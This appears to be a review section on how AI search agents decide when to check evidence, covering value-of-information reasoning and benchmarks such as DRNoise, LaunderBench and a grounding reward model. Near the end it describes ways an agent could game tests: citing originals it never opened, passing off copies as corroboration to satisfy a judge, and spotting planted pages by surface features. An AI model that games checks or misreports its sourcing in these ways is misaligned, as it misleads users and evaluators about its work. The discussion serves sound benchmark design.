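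Torsell finds forerunners of Good's result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, which is useful because an agent is seldom sure that it has understood a page correctly.

The theorem concerns averages, calculated with the reasoner's own probabilities. Even an ideal reasoner can read a false page and end up worse off in a particular case. The proof also makes assumptions that may not hold for an AI agent:

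- The evidence is free, whereas searches cost money and time.
- The reasoner draws the right conclusion from each result, whereas an agent can misread a page or trust it too much.
- Looking doesn't affect how good the available acts are.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* illustrates the third assumption with someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary first is free but spoils the novel. An agent rarely has this problem when it looks something up, but it might if emailing a company to check a rumour warned the company that a journalist was interested. Schwarz's other counterexamples mostly involve someone who has predicted the reasoner's choice. The first two assumptions matter most for a search agent.

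### A worked example

A user about to drive to a small campsite asks an agent whether it is open. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance it is closed. If the agent wrongly says it is open, the user loses 100 minutes. If the agent hedges or says it is closed, the user goes to a larger campsite and loses 8 minutes.

Without a check, saying that the campsite is open loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 minutes on average, while hedging loses 8, so the agent should hedge.

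Suppose the campsite's booking system is always right. The user loses nothing in the 90% of cases where it shows the campsite is open, and 8 minutes in the other 10%. The average loss is 0.8 minutes, so this perfect check is worth 8 − 0.8 = 7.2 minutes.

A local blog reports 60% of closures and never reports a false one. It therefore reports a closure in 6% of cases, and the user loses 8 minutes. In the other 94%, the probability that the campsite is closed falls to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3%. Asserting that it is open then costs about 4.3 minutes on average, which is less than hedging. The average cost with the blog is

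0.06 × 8 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.48

so the blog is worth 8 − 4.48 = 3.52 minutes.

If the agent has already read the blog, checking a second site that copies it is worth nothing, because the copy can't change the decision. If the first blog reported no closure, checking an independent blog with the same error rates would still be worth about 2.3 minutes.

A check can have negative value if the agent misreads what it finds. Suppose someone posts on a forum that the campsite is "open all year", and would have posted this whether or not it was true. An ideal reasoner would ignore the post and hedge, which would lose the user 8 minutes. An agent that took the post as confirmation would say that the campsite is open, which would lose the user 10 minutes on average. Reading the post therefore makes the user 2 minutes worse off on average, even though it was free to read.

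### How stakes and priors change the level of checking

Now suppose that reading the blog counts as 1 minute and consulting the booking system counts as 3. The table shows the average total for each option in minutes.

| Chance that the campsite is closed | Cost of wrongly saying "open" | No check | Blog | Booking system | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 | Assert without checking |
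| 10% | 50 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | Blog |
| 10% | 100 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 3.8 | Booking system |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.1 | Assert without checking |
| 70% | 100 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 | Hedge without checking |

Only the stakes change in the first three rows. With a 10% chance of closure, checking the blog is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about 25 minutes, and checking the booking system is the better choice above 58 minutes.

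The fourth row could be August, when the general principle that nearly every campsite is open is enough. The last row could be January. Checking the blog is then useless, because even if it reports no closure, there is still a 48% chance that the campsite is closed, so the agent should hedge anyway. Checking the booking system could change the decision, but it would save only 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 minutes on average, which is less than the check takes.

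Starting with the quickest source can take longer overall. In the third row, an agent that reads the blog first and then confirms an apparent opening with the booking system takes 4.6 minutes on average, compared with 3.8 for going straight to the booking system. The agent can skip the second step only when the blog reports a closure, which happens 6% of the time.

An agent will rarely have such exact numbers, but rough ones are often enough. Here, the booking system remains the best option whenever a mistake would cost more than 58. If the agent doesn't know what a mistake would cost the user, it can ask.

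### Checking a stored fact before acting on it

The same reasoning applies to facts that an agent has saved from earlier conversations. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address stored sixty days ago. An agent might reasonably send routine printed documents there without checking the address, but confirm it before sending something valuable. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to check it from its age and source alone.

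Let *p* be the probability that the stored fact is wrong, θ the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and κ the cost of not acting. If the agent would otherwise decline to act, a check that costs *c* is worth making when

*c* < π(κ − θ*p*⁺)

where π is the probability that the check confirms the fact, and *p*⁺ is the probability that the fact is wrong despite the confirmation. Without the check, the agent pays κ. A confirmation lets it act instead, at an average cost of θ*p*⁺, and if there is no confirmation, it still pays κ. The right-hand side is therefore the average saving. For a perfect check, *p*⁺ is zero and π is 1 − *p*, so the saving is (1 − *p*)κ. With the campsite's figures this is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, as before.

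Wang and colleagues prove that as the stakes rise, an agent's best choice can change from acting without checking, to checking, to declining without checking. Suppose *p* is still 10%, κ is 8, and a check costs 1 and is right 95% of the time. The agent should then check if a mistake would cost between about 22 and 1,176. Below that range, it should act without checking. Above it, the agent should decline without checking, because the 0.6% chance of error that remains after a confirmation is too high at such stakes. An agent that responded to higher stakes only by checking more would run checks that aren't worth their cost in this last range.

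The program AMV-Guard estimates these quantities before an agent acts and selects checks accordingly. In a simulated environment where agents send messages and change phone settings, its checks cost 1.22 units per task, compared with 1.84 for a version that chose all its checks before seeing any results. Neither version allowed a harmful action caused by a wrong stored fact or blocked a safe action. A policy of making every useful check its budget allowed cost 1.98 units and still allowed harmful actions in 23.7% of cases, because it didn't account for the risk that remained after the checks.

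When Wang and colleagues varied only the cost of a mistake, AMV-Guard checked 0% of low-cost cases, 15.8% of medium-cost cases and 62.8% of high-cost cases. Its results were weaker in a second environment, where checking cost 21% less than with the fixed version, but agents completed 28.0% of tasks instead of 30.5%, and harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases. The experiment specified the cost of each mistake in both environments, but someone has to supply that information outside a simulation.

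### One false summary among true records

An agent can also skip a check that it is capable of making. *DRNoise* (July 2026) is a test of 100 tasks whose answers follow from records but do not appear in any single one. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. It can work this out from supplier codes, certificate expiry dates and delivery times. A second set of records, from accounts and the factory gate, leads to the same answer, Brindle Components.

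The researchers ran each task twice. The second time, they added one document that directly stated a wrong answer, in this case a short trade-magazine review that named Orison Fabrication. All the true records were still available. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last column covers only tasks that the model solved without the false summary.

| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
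|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost little accuracy only because it had solved few tasks to begin with. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better in MiroFlow, a different research system, but its accuracy still fell from 70% to 22%.

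GPT-5.4's searches returned at least one true record in all 100 tasks, so finding only the false summary does not explain its failures. But it searched less, making 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records for 16 tasks instead of 45. In the run the researchers examined most closely, it switched to the false answer on 68 of the 81 tasks it had solved, and it had a complete set of records for only 10 of those 68.

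A small chance of stopping early adds up over a long search. Suppose an agent needs *m* further steps to refute a false summary, and stops and accepts the summary with probability *s* before each one. It then gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

An agent with a 20% chance of stopping before each of four steps has a 59% chance of stopping before it completes them all. The same agent could get every one of these tasks right without the summary. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before using it.

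Early stopping doesn't explain every failure. In another supplier task, GPT-5.4 made nine searches with the false summary present and five without it. Those nine searches returned enough records to identify the right supplier. The records also showed that the supplier in the false summary had delivered a shipment 36 minutes late, but the model still named that supplier.

### What helped against the false summary

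The researchers tried several changes with GPT-5.4, using a single run in which it had answered 12 of the 100 tasks correctly with the false summary present.

| Change | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify the answer and keep searching | 28 |
| Warning about summaries, with an instruction to follow the records if they conflict | 67 |
| Requirement to cite at least two independent records | 64 |
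| A true report that states the answer, in place of one set of records | 63 |
| All the records supplied at the start, with the false summary | 91 |
| All the records supplied at the start, without the false summary | 100 |

When the model was given all the records, it got only 9 tasks wrong, so it must have correctly answered at least 59 of the 68 tasks where it had switched to the false answer. The model can therefore usually resolve the conflict when it has all the records. This result doesn't show how many of the original failures came from stopping early, because supplying the records also removed the need to search.

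The general instruction helped much less than the specific ones, probably because it's unclear from "verify" what would count as verification. The specific instructions direct the agent past the summary to the records, but they also describe the trap the researchers had set. A developer who doesn't know in advance what kind of page will mislead an agent can't give such a precise warning.

The source's apparent authority made some difference. When the false claim came from a hesitant, anonymous forum post, GPT-5.4 answered 35 tasks correctly. When it came from an official audit report, the model answered 12 correctly, the same number as for the trade magazine.

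DRNoise is a constructed test, and its results don't show how often agents are wrong on the open web. Every added summary is false and every relevant record is true, so an agent that ignored all summaries would have an advantage here that it wouldn't have elsewhere. Real records can be wrong too, as the amended police accounts show. The agents also saw only extracts of up to 512 tokens and couldn't open full pages.

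It may even be sensible for an agent to trust a summary without checking it. If one summary in 1,000 were false and a wrong answer were as bad as making 100 extra searches, the average harm from trusting summaries would equal 0.1 extra searches per question. GPT-5.4 made 2.6 more searches per task when it had no summary to rely on. This argument only justifies stopping early, not reporting that every shipment was on time after finding a record of the late delivery.

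### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

Agents also stop early when nobody has planted a false document. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, which examines each step of an agent's search as well as its final answer. Experts labelled 190 searches by hand, and a language model then applied the same labels to 28,493 searches on seven sets of questions. Evidence counted as good if it was clear and sufficient to answer the question.

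All the agents used models with about 7 billion parameters. Some had only instructions, some also had worked examples, and four had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 63.1% | 3.0% |
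| With worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

Training made agents less hasty but also more likely to hold back an answer they could have given. Ideally, they would answer if and only if the evidence was good. An overall measure of how far they departed from this ideal barely changed, from 0.329 with instructions only to 0.309 after training.

Shao and colleagues' ideal doesn't account for stakes or priors. In the worked example, the agent's best option was to tell a user in August that the campsite is open, without checking, but by their standard that agent has answered too soon. On the questions they tested, however, early answers were mostly bad guesses. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and only 8.4% when they had no supporting evidence. Shao and colleagues had removed questions that the agents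 could answer without searching, so the agents had less chance to do well from memory.

Newer agents have similar problems in realistic work. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) had seven agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, update the user documentation of real software projects. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent missed decisive evidence and made a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, it edited the first suitable page it found and left other affected pages out of date. The agents had access to each project's code and existing documentation, so they could usually have found the evidence.

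### Rules for when to stop searching

An agent can list the facts that an answer requires and stop searching when it has evidence for all of them. For example, to name the mayor of a composer's birthplace, it must find the town and then its mayor. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) adds a separate program that compares each required fact with everything the agent has retrieved and labels it matched, partly matched or unsupported. The search ends when every fact is matched.

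Roh and Han tested this on three sets of questions with a fixed pool of paragraphs that always contained the answer. An agent with 3 billion parameters usually kept searching until it had used all eight rounds it was allowed. When the list of required facts came from the question set's own annotations, HALT cut the number of rounds by 20% to 45%, and the share of exactly correct answers changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. In practice, a model has to write the list from the question alone. When one did, HALT cut the number of rounds by only 2% to 18%.

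A larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, had the opposite problem. It nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of the questions, depending on the set, it stopped before HALT had matched every fact. Making it continue on those questions raised its overall accuracy by about 3 to 8 points. The same list of facts can therefore help detect both when an agent has searched enough and when it needs to keep searching.

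HALT stopped much less often in open searches of Wikipedia, ending the search early for only 6.4% of questions. It checks only whether the retrieved text supports a fact, not whether the text is reliable. The false review in DRNoise stated that Orison Fabrication had the certificate and delivered on time, so HALT might have matched both facts and stopped. Roh and Han didn't test HALT with false documents.

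Another approach is to predict whether a further search will help. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stop or Clarify?*, describe a method called SEAC for programs that judge claims as supported, refuted or undecided. After each judgement, SEAC calculates

risk of stopping + expected gain from searching − cost of searching

and searches again if the total exceeds a threshold. The risk is higher when the program is unsure or its evidence is thin or contradictory. The expected gain comes from the 20 most similar cases in which the program searched again, and depends on how much those searches reduced the risk and improved the evidence. With Dong and colleagues' cost of 0.10 and threshold of 0.56, a risk of 0.4 and an expected gain of 0.3 give a total of 0.6, so the program searches. If similar searches had gained only 0.1, the total would be 0.4 and it would stop.

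SEAC was more accurate than the best alternative on all three sets of claims: 71.3% against 66.7% on scientific claims, 65.4% against 63.3% on political ones, and 64.0% against 60.9% on claims about Wikipedia articles. The difference on scientific claims could be due to chance.

It is unclear how much of this comes from deciding well when to stop. SEAC averaged one extra search per claim on the scientific and political claims, which was the most it could make on the political ones. The Wikipedia claims, where it averaged 0.64, are the only ones on which it clearly often chose not to search. One altered version made no extra searches on the scientific claims and still scored 71.0%, because other parts of the system could also change the verdict.

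A further search can also do harm. Among 300 scientific claims, 52 verdicts changed from wrong to right after the extra search, but 18 changed from right to wrong. Good's theorem leaves out this risk of misreading. The result also fits the finding that citations became less reliable as models made more tool calls. A stopping rule that counts only the resources a search uses will therefore lead to too many searches.

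Developers can also train an agent to decide when to stop searching, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *ToE*. Their agent receives a reward when a search makes the evidence more reliable and a small penalty for each search.

HALT, SEAC and ToE estimate how good the evidence is, but none accounts for how much a mistake would matter to the user, so they would search as hard to answer a pub quiz question as to confirm the dose of a medicine. The condition for stored facts does account for this, but it also needs the probability that the fact is wrong, which an agent could estimate partly from the gaps and conflicts that HALT and SEAC detect. The agent would then stop early on the quiz question if a mistake hardly mattered, and keep checking the dose until the remaining risk was small enough or it had to tell the user to ask a pharmacist.

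## Training AI agents to recognise what settles a claim

An agent checking the dose of a medicine has to know that the manufacturer's leaflet would settle the question and that ten forum posts would not. Stopping rules assume the agent already knows this. Researchers have begun to test and train parts of this knowledge in language models.

Suppose a user asks whether a new tram line carried two million passengers in its first year. The agent has four things to do:

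- **Identify the type of claim.** This is a recorded figure, so the anchor is the operator's published count.
- **Find the evidence root.** Five news stories give the figure, and all five took it from one press release.
- **Choose what to read.** The agent can stop at the news stories or open the operator's annual table.
- **Let the finding limit the answer.** If the agent can't reach the table, it should write "according to the operator".

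### Mistaking repetition for proof

LaunderBench tests whether models trace a claim to its origin and limit their answers to what that origin supports. Jiao and colleagues gave twelve models 100 scenarios, each with five invented web pages. All five pages trace back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous guess or satire mistaken for fact, and each page shows which others it cites. The model had to answer a question and say how well established the answer was. Ninety-six scenarios also had a matched control, in which at least two independent primary records supported the same claim. Without the controls, a model that doubted everything would get a perfect score.

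The table shows how often each model presented the claim as established fact.

| Model | One weak origin | Independent records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
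| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |

When the six models with the highest rates accepted a weak claim, 79% of their answers explicitly cited agreement among several sources. But when one page warned that the claim came from a single unsupported source, none of the twelve models accepted it more than 4% of the time.

The exact percentages depend on which model wrote the scenarios. Claude Opus wrote the original set, on which the five commercial models with the highest rates averaged 67%. Their average fell to 31% on a new set written by o3 and 39% on one written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five models with rates near zero accepted no weak claims in either new set, so the division between the two groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

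### Changing only the links

A model can get a low rate either by following the citations or by noticing that the origin sounds unreliable. To distinguish between these, Jiao and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair had the same question, claim and neutral wording on every page, and differed only in two citation links. The links led back to a single registry entry in one scenario and to two independent entries in the other.

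Three of the twelve models accepted far more claims with two origins than with one. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims with one origin and 93 with two, o3 accepted 12 and 71, and Claude Opus accepted 0 and 50. The acceptance rates of the other nine rose by no more than 11 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested separately, accepted 18 and 99.

Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet had accepted almost no weak claims in the main test, but here they accepted 68 and 53 of the claims with one origin. Their earlier caution must have come largely from the wording of the weak page. Caution of that kind is useful against an anonymous guess, but less so against a press release, which is rarely worded tentatively.

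Wording affected every model. When the registry entries were replaced with personal notes in which the writer called the claim a guess, no model accepted more than 4 of 100 claims, even with two independent notes. However, the pairs all follow one template, and each model answered each version only once.

### Recognising a weak source and then ignoring it

Many models could identify a weak origin when asked. GPT-4o labelled 97 of the 100 weak-origin scenarios correctly, although it had presented 72 of the claims as established when answering the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all 100 correctly but had presented 29 of the claims as established. GPT-4o mini labelled only 29 scenarios correctly.

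Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini increasing amounts of help on 30 scenarios. It still accepted 22 claims when given a complete list of which page cited which, and 6 when given a list of the origins. It accepted none when the researchers supplied the conclusion, for example that everything rested on a single unverified origin.

This matters when one agent reads the pages and another writes the answer from its notes. GPT-4o accepted 76 of 100 weak claims when it worked from its own prose briefing without the pages. It accepted only 3 when the briefing also included its own label for the evidence. Four OpenAI models given a briefing and an explicit verdict by Claude Opus accepted, in total, none of 400 weak claims and all 384 controls.

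The writers followed wrong verdicts almost as often as right ones. Jiao and colleagues deliberately used a weak model that wrongly labelled 41 of the 100 scenarios as independently supported. The four writers accepted the claim in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong verdict, and in none of the 236 with a right one. With an explicit verdict, the whole system is therefore about as good as the model that supplies it. A developer has to test that model on well-supported claims too. Mistral-7B labelled every weak origin correctly, but only 1 of the 96 well-supported controls, because it called nearly everything weak.

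The verdict worked equally well as a fixed sentence or a structured data record, as long as nobody rewrote it. When Opus explained the evidence in its own words, the writers accepted only 344 of the 384 controls, because Opus sometimes added reservations.

Web pages don't always show their links, so an agent often has to work out who copied whom from dates and similar wording. Jiao and colleagues also tested models on 20 documented cases of circular reporting, such as a false story about who invented the toaster. Given only the pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Opus presented 1. Opus recalled some of the corrections, so its result doesn't show how well it traces sources.

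For ten of these cases, the researchers added the unsourced Wikipedia edit in which the claim first appeared. GPT-4o mini treated the edit as another source that agreed, and still accepted seven of the ten claims, the same number as before. Showing an agent where a claim came from may therefore not change its judgement.

### A reward for independent evidence

Training could teach agents to use the evidence they recognise as settling a claim. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts with 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that an automatic checker had accepted as correct. In 85 (33.2%), several citations traced back to the same underlying evidence. Another 32 overlooked a conflict between sources, and 23 had no valid citation for a central claim. A reward based only on correctness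 would score all 256 answers the same, despite these faults.

They therefore grade grounding, which is how well an answer rests on the pages behind it, with up to six checks in order:

1. A central claim cites a page that exists and is about the right subject.
2. At least two cited sources support the claim.
3. Those sources have at least two independent roots.
4. The answer notices any conflict between the sources.
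5. If the sources agree, the answer doesn't overstate or understate them. If they conflict, it says which source takes which position.
6. If they conflict, the answer weighs them by authority, date and internal consistency.

The label is the number of the first check that the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The reward is

(label − 1) / 6

This suits claims that need corroboration, but not claims that one record can settle. If an agent quotes a minister and cites only the recording, it fails the second check and earns a reward of 1/6. If it also cites a news story based on the same recording, the reward rises to 1/3, although the story adds no evidence.

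A reward is calculated many thousands of times, so each calculation must use little compute. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a small model to do the grading. Ordinary answers rarely reached the later checks, so they built training cases by adding pages to real search results and rewriting the answers. The 4-billion-parameter grader's accuracy on 1,160 test cases rose from 38.3% to 83.9%.

This grader was then used to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write answers. The model couldn't search and had only a fixed set of pages for each question. A different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled its answers to 512 questions, and the mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

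### Better grounding or a better score?

The full distribution shows where the improvement came from:

| Label | Meaning | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | One source | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Several sources, one root | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | Missed a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Misstated agreement or didn't attribute a conflict | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Weighed a conflict badly | 20 | 33 |
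| 7 | Passed every check | 25 | 50 |

The largest change is that the model almost always gave a valid citation after training. Before training, answers with a valid citation had a mean label of 3.88. If training had only reduced the answers without one from 186 to 20, and the others had kept that average, the overall mean would have been

(20 × 1 + 492 × 3.88) / 512 ≈ 3.77

That is about two thirds of the actual rise. Adding citations is useful, but it doesn't take any judgement about whether sources are independent.

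The number of answers that relied on one root rose from 123 to 172 because many more answers reached that check. The share of those answers that failed it fell from 43% to 35%. The model therefore seems to have learned something about independence, though much less than the overall score suggests.

The agent could also have learned to satisfy the judge without checking claims any better. A small model, not Gemini, gave the rewards in training, so the improvement can't come only from tricks that fooled that model. But Gemini applied the same six checks, so any habit that satisfies their wording would raise both models' scores. For instance, an answer might describe two copies of a press release as separate reports.

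Zhao and colleagues describe a good way to detect this. If all the pages that support a claim share one root, no honest answer can get a label above 3. A higher label would mean that the judge made a mistake or the model passed off copies as corroboration. They don't report the result. They also didn't reward or measure factual accuracy in this experiment, so the answers may have become better cited without being correct more often.

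Another approach is to improve the judge during training. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) alternately revised the written instructions of an agent that does tasks and an agent that judges its work, without retraining either model. On financial research questions, the first agent's score rose from 92.8 to 96.5. The judge's agreement with the benchmark about which of two answers was better rose from 67.9% to 75.0%. Revising only the judge raised its agreement to just 68.8%, perhaps because it saw no new kinds of mistake. But another language model supplied the benchmark's verdicts, so the problem of pleasing a judge remains.

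### Training an agent to search, read and stop

The OpenFC method trains a model in the steps that lead to a verdict. Wang and colleagues let an 8-billion-parameter model search, open pages or stop and give a verdict, with at most 30 searches and page visits per claim. The model first learned from 4,361 successful checks by a larger model, after GPT-5.1 had reviewed the steps and corrected some of them. It then practised on claims that it didn't yet get right every time.

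A correct verdict earned 1 point, correct formatting earned 0.05, and using few steps earned a bonus of up to 0.15. An agent that made three or fewer searches and visits got no bonus, so it couldn't earn one by stopping immediately. For longer attempts, the bonus halved for every two steps beyond the length of the shortest successful attempt.

The model's average accuracy on six sets of claims rose from 50.6% before training to 57.7% after the first stage and 70.4% after the second. The second stage added 17.5 percentage points on the three sets that had also supplied training claims, but only 7.9 on the other three, so some of what the model learned was probably specific to the sets used in training.

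None of these rewards depends on the kind of source the agent used. The trained agent opened 2.35 pages per claim on average, and a separate model summarised each page for it, so it never read an original itself. A version trained with the economy bonus, but without the full method's extra weight on difficult verdicts, opened 0.59 pages per claim. It was nearly as accurate as the full version on scientific claims (88.8% against 89.9%) but worse on general claims from fact-checkers (70.6% against 75.4%). If search snippets are usually good enough, rewarding verdicts and economy can teach an agent not to open originals.

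The closest work to training an agent to choose a level concerns its use of memory. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, had an agent write down what it remembered about each query and also retrieve passages from Wikipedia. The agent then stated which of the two its answer rested on, and earned a reward if the answer matched that source. Its reasoning had no basis in the available information in about 4% of cases, compared with 16.0% under an earlier training method.

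If memory and the passage give the same answer, either declaration will match, so the reward doesn't always reflect whether the declaration is honest. The agent also chose only between memory and an encyclopedia, and never had to choose between a news story and the record it was based on.

Together, these experiments show that training can improve citations, verdicts and the use of retrieved text, but not that an agent can learn to classify a claim and choose evidence to suit it. OpenFC's agent may have learned some of this, since the best evidence for a statistic differs from the best evidence for a scientific finding, but its accuracy could also have improved for other reasons. It is also only an inference that one agent could combine all four parts of the skill.

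### Records that keep the verdict with the claim

An agent that has traced a claim to its root needs a way to pass that finding on. Rasheed and colleagues propose a provenance record for this purpose, a graph that links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims, and labels each link, for example as "supports" or "contradicts". They suggest four measures of its quality:

- the share of claims with a complete path back to a source;
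- the share of citations in which the source supports the claim;
- the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses;
- the time an expert needs to check a claim.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with an example but haven't tested them. None of the measures shows whether a source is the original or whether two sources derive from the same one. A report that Veramoor was founded in 1204 could get full marks on the first three, since every page gives that date and none disputes it. The record that Jiao and colleagues pass between models would fill this gap, because it shows whether the evidence is independent, circular or from a single unverified origin. Jiao and colleagues have since added the number of independent sources to the record.

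Few developers publish even simpler records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

### A test for choosing the level

No published test seems to score an agent's choice of where to check a claim. According to *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), existing tests score short answers, full reports, citation accuracy and the way agents find and use evidence. *SourceBench* (2026) comes closer because it rates the web pages that AI answers cite, and one of its criteria favours primary sources. But it doesn't assess whether a particular claim needed a primary source.

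A suitable test could use claims whose type and anchor the designers know, together with a closed collection of pages. For each claim, the designers would plant evidence at every level: news stories or a review, an original record, and background facts that bear on the claim. The agent would earn points for a correct answer and lose some for each item it looked up.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a correct answer, and loses 1 point for reading a derivative account and 2 for reading a primary source. The table shows average scores for three kinds of claim, based on invented accuracy rates. The agent is right about the quotation 50% of the time using general knowledge, 60% using a news story and 100% using the recording. For the drug's effect, the rates are 50% using general knowledge, 90% using a systematic review and 60% using one trial. The agent can refute the impossible figure with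 arithmetic alone.

| What the agent relies on | Quotation | Drug's effect | Impossible figure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Derivative account | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7.3 |
| Primary source | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Best level for each claim | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8.7 |

An agent that always checks the primary source does no better here than one that never checks anything. Only an agent that chooses evidence to suit the claim can average 8.7. The designers should repeat the calculation with several different penalties, since the best choice also depends on the stakes.

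An agent might also choose the right page and misread it. To distinguish this from choosing the wrong page, the designers could run each claim a second time and give the agent the evidence that settles it. If the agent then answers correctly, its earlier mistake was probably in choosing evidence. If it still answers wrongly, it can't read or apply that evidence, and choosing better wouldn't help.

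### How an agent could cheat

An agent could take its answer from a news story and cite the original by copying the link from the story, which would make it look as if it had checked the primary source. The test should therefore give credit only for sources that the agent opened. An agent could still open the original and ignore it, so in some items the original should contradict the news story on a detail needed to answer the question. An agent that repeats the story's version has not used the original, even if it cites it.

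If the original settled the claim in every training item, an agent could succeed by always trusting it. Some items should therefore pair an altered record with a later investigation that explains the alteration. Others should contain an accurate summary, so that opening the original only adds work. The training set also needs well-supported claims, as in LaunderBench, to catch an agent that hedges every answer.

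Agents can also recognise planted pages by superficial features. When Zhao and colleagues first added pages to real search results, a simple rule based on date format, tidy text and length identified 90.5% of the additions with no false alarms. The rule stopped working after they matched the formatting to the surrounding pages. Without such precautions, an agent could learn to spot the planted page and never consider what kind of evidence it contains.

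The wording of a claim can also give away which source to check. If every claim with quotation marks requires a recording, an agent can learn that pattern without understanding why. The designers could prevent this by asking different questions about the same sentence, such as whether a minister called a bridge safe and whether the bridge is safe.

Mistakes in the answer key are harder to detect than cheating. Designers can usually agree on what settles a quotation or a recorded figure, but experts may disagree about which studies would settle a causal claim. Where they disagree, the test should leave the claim out or accept more than one answer, even though users often need the most help with such claims.
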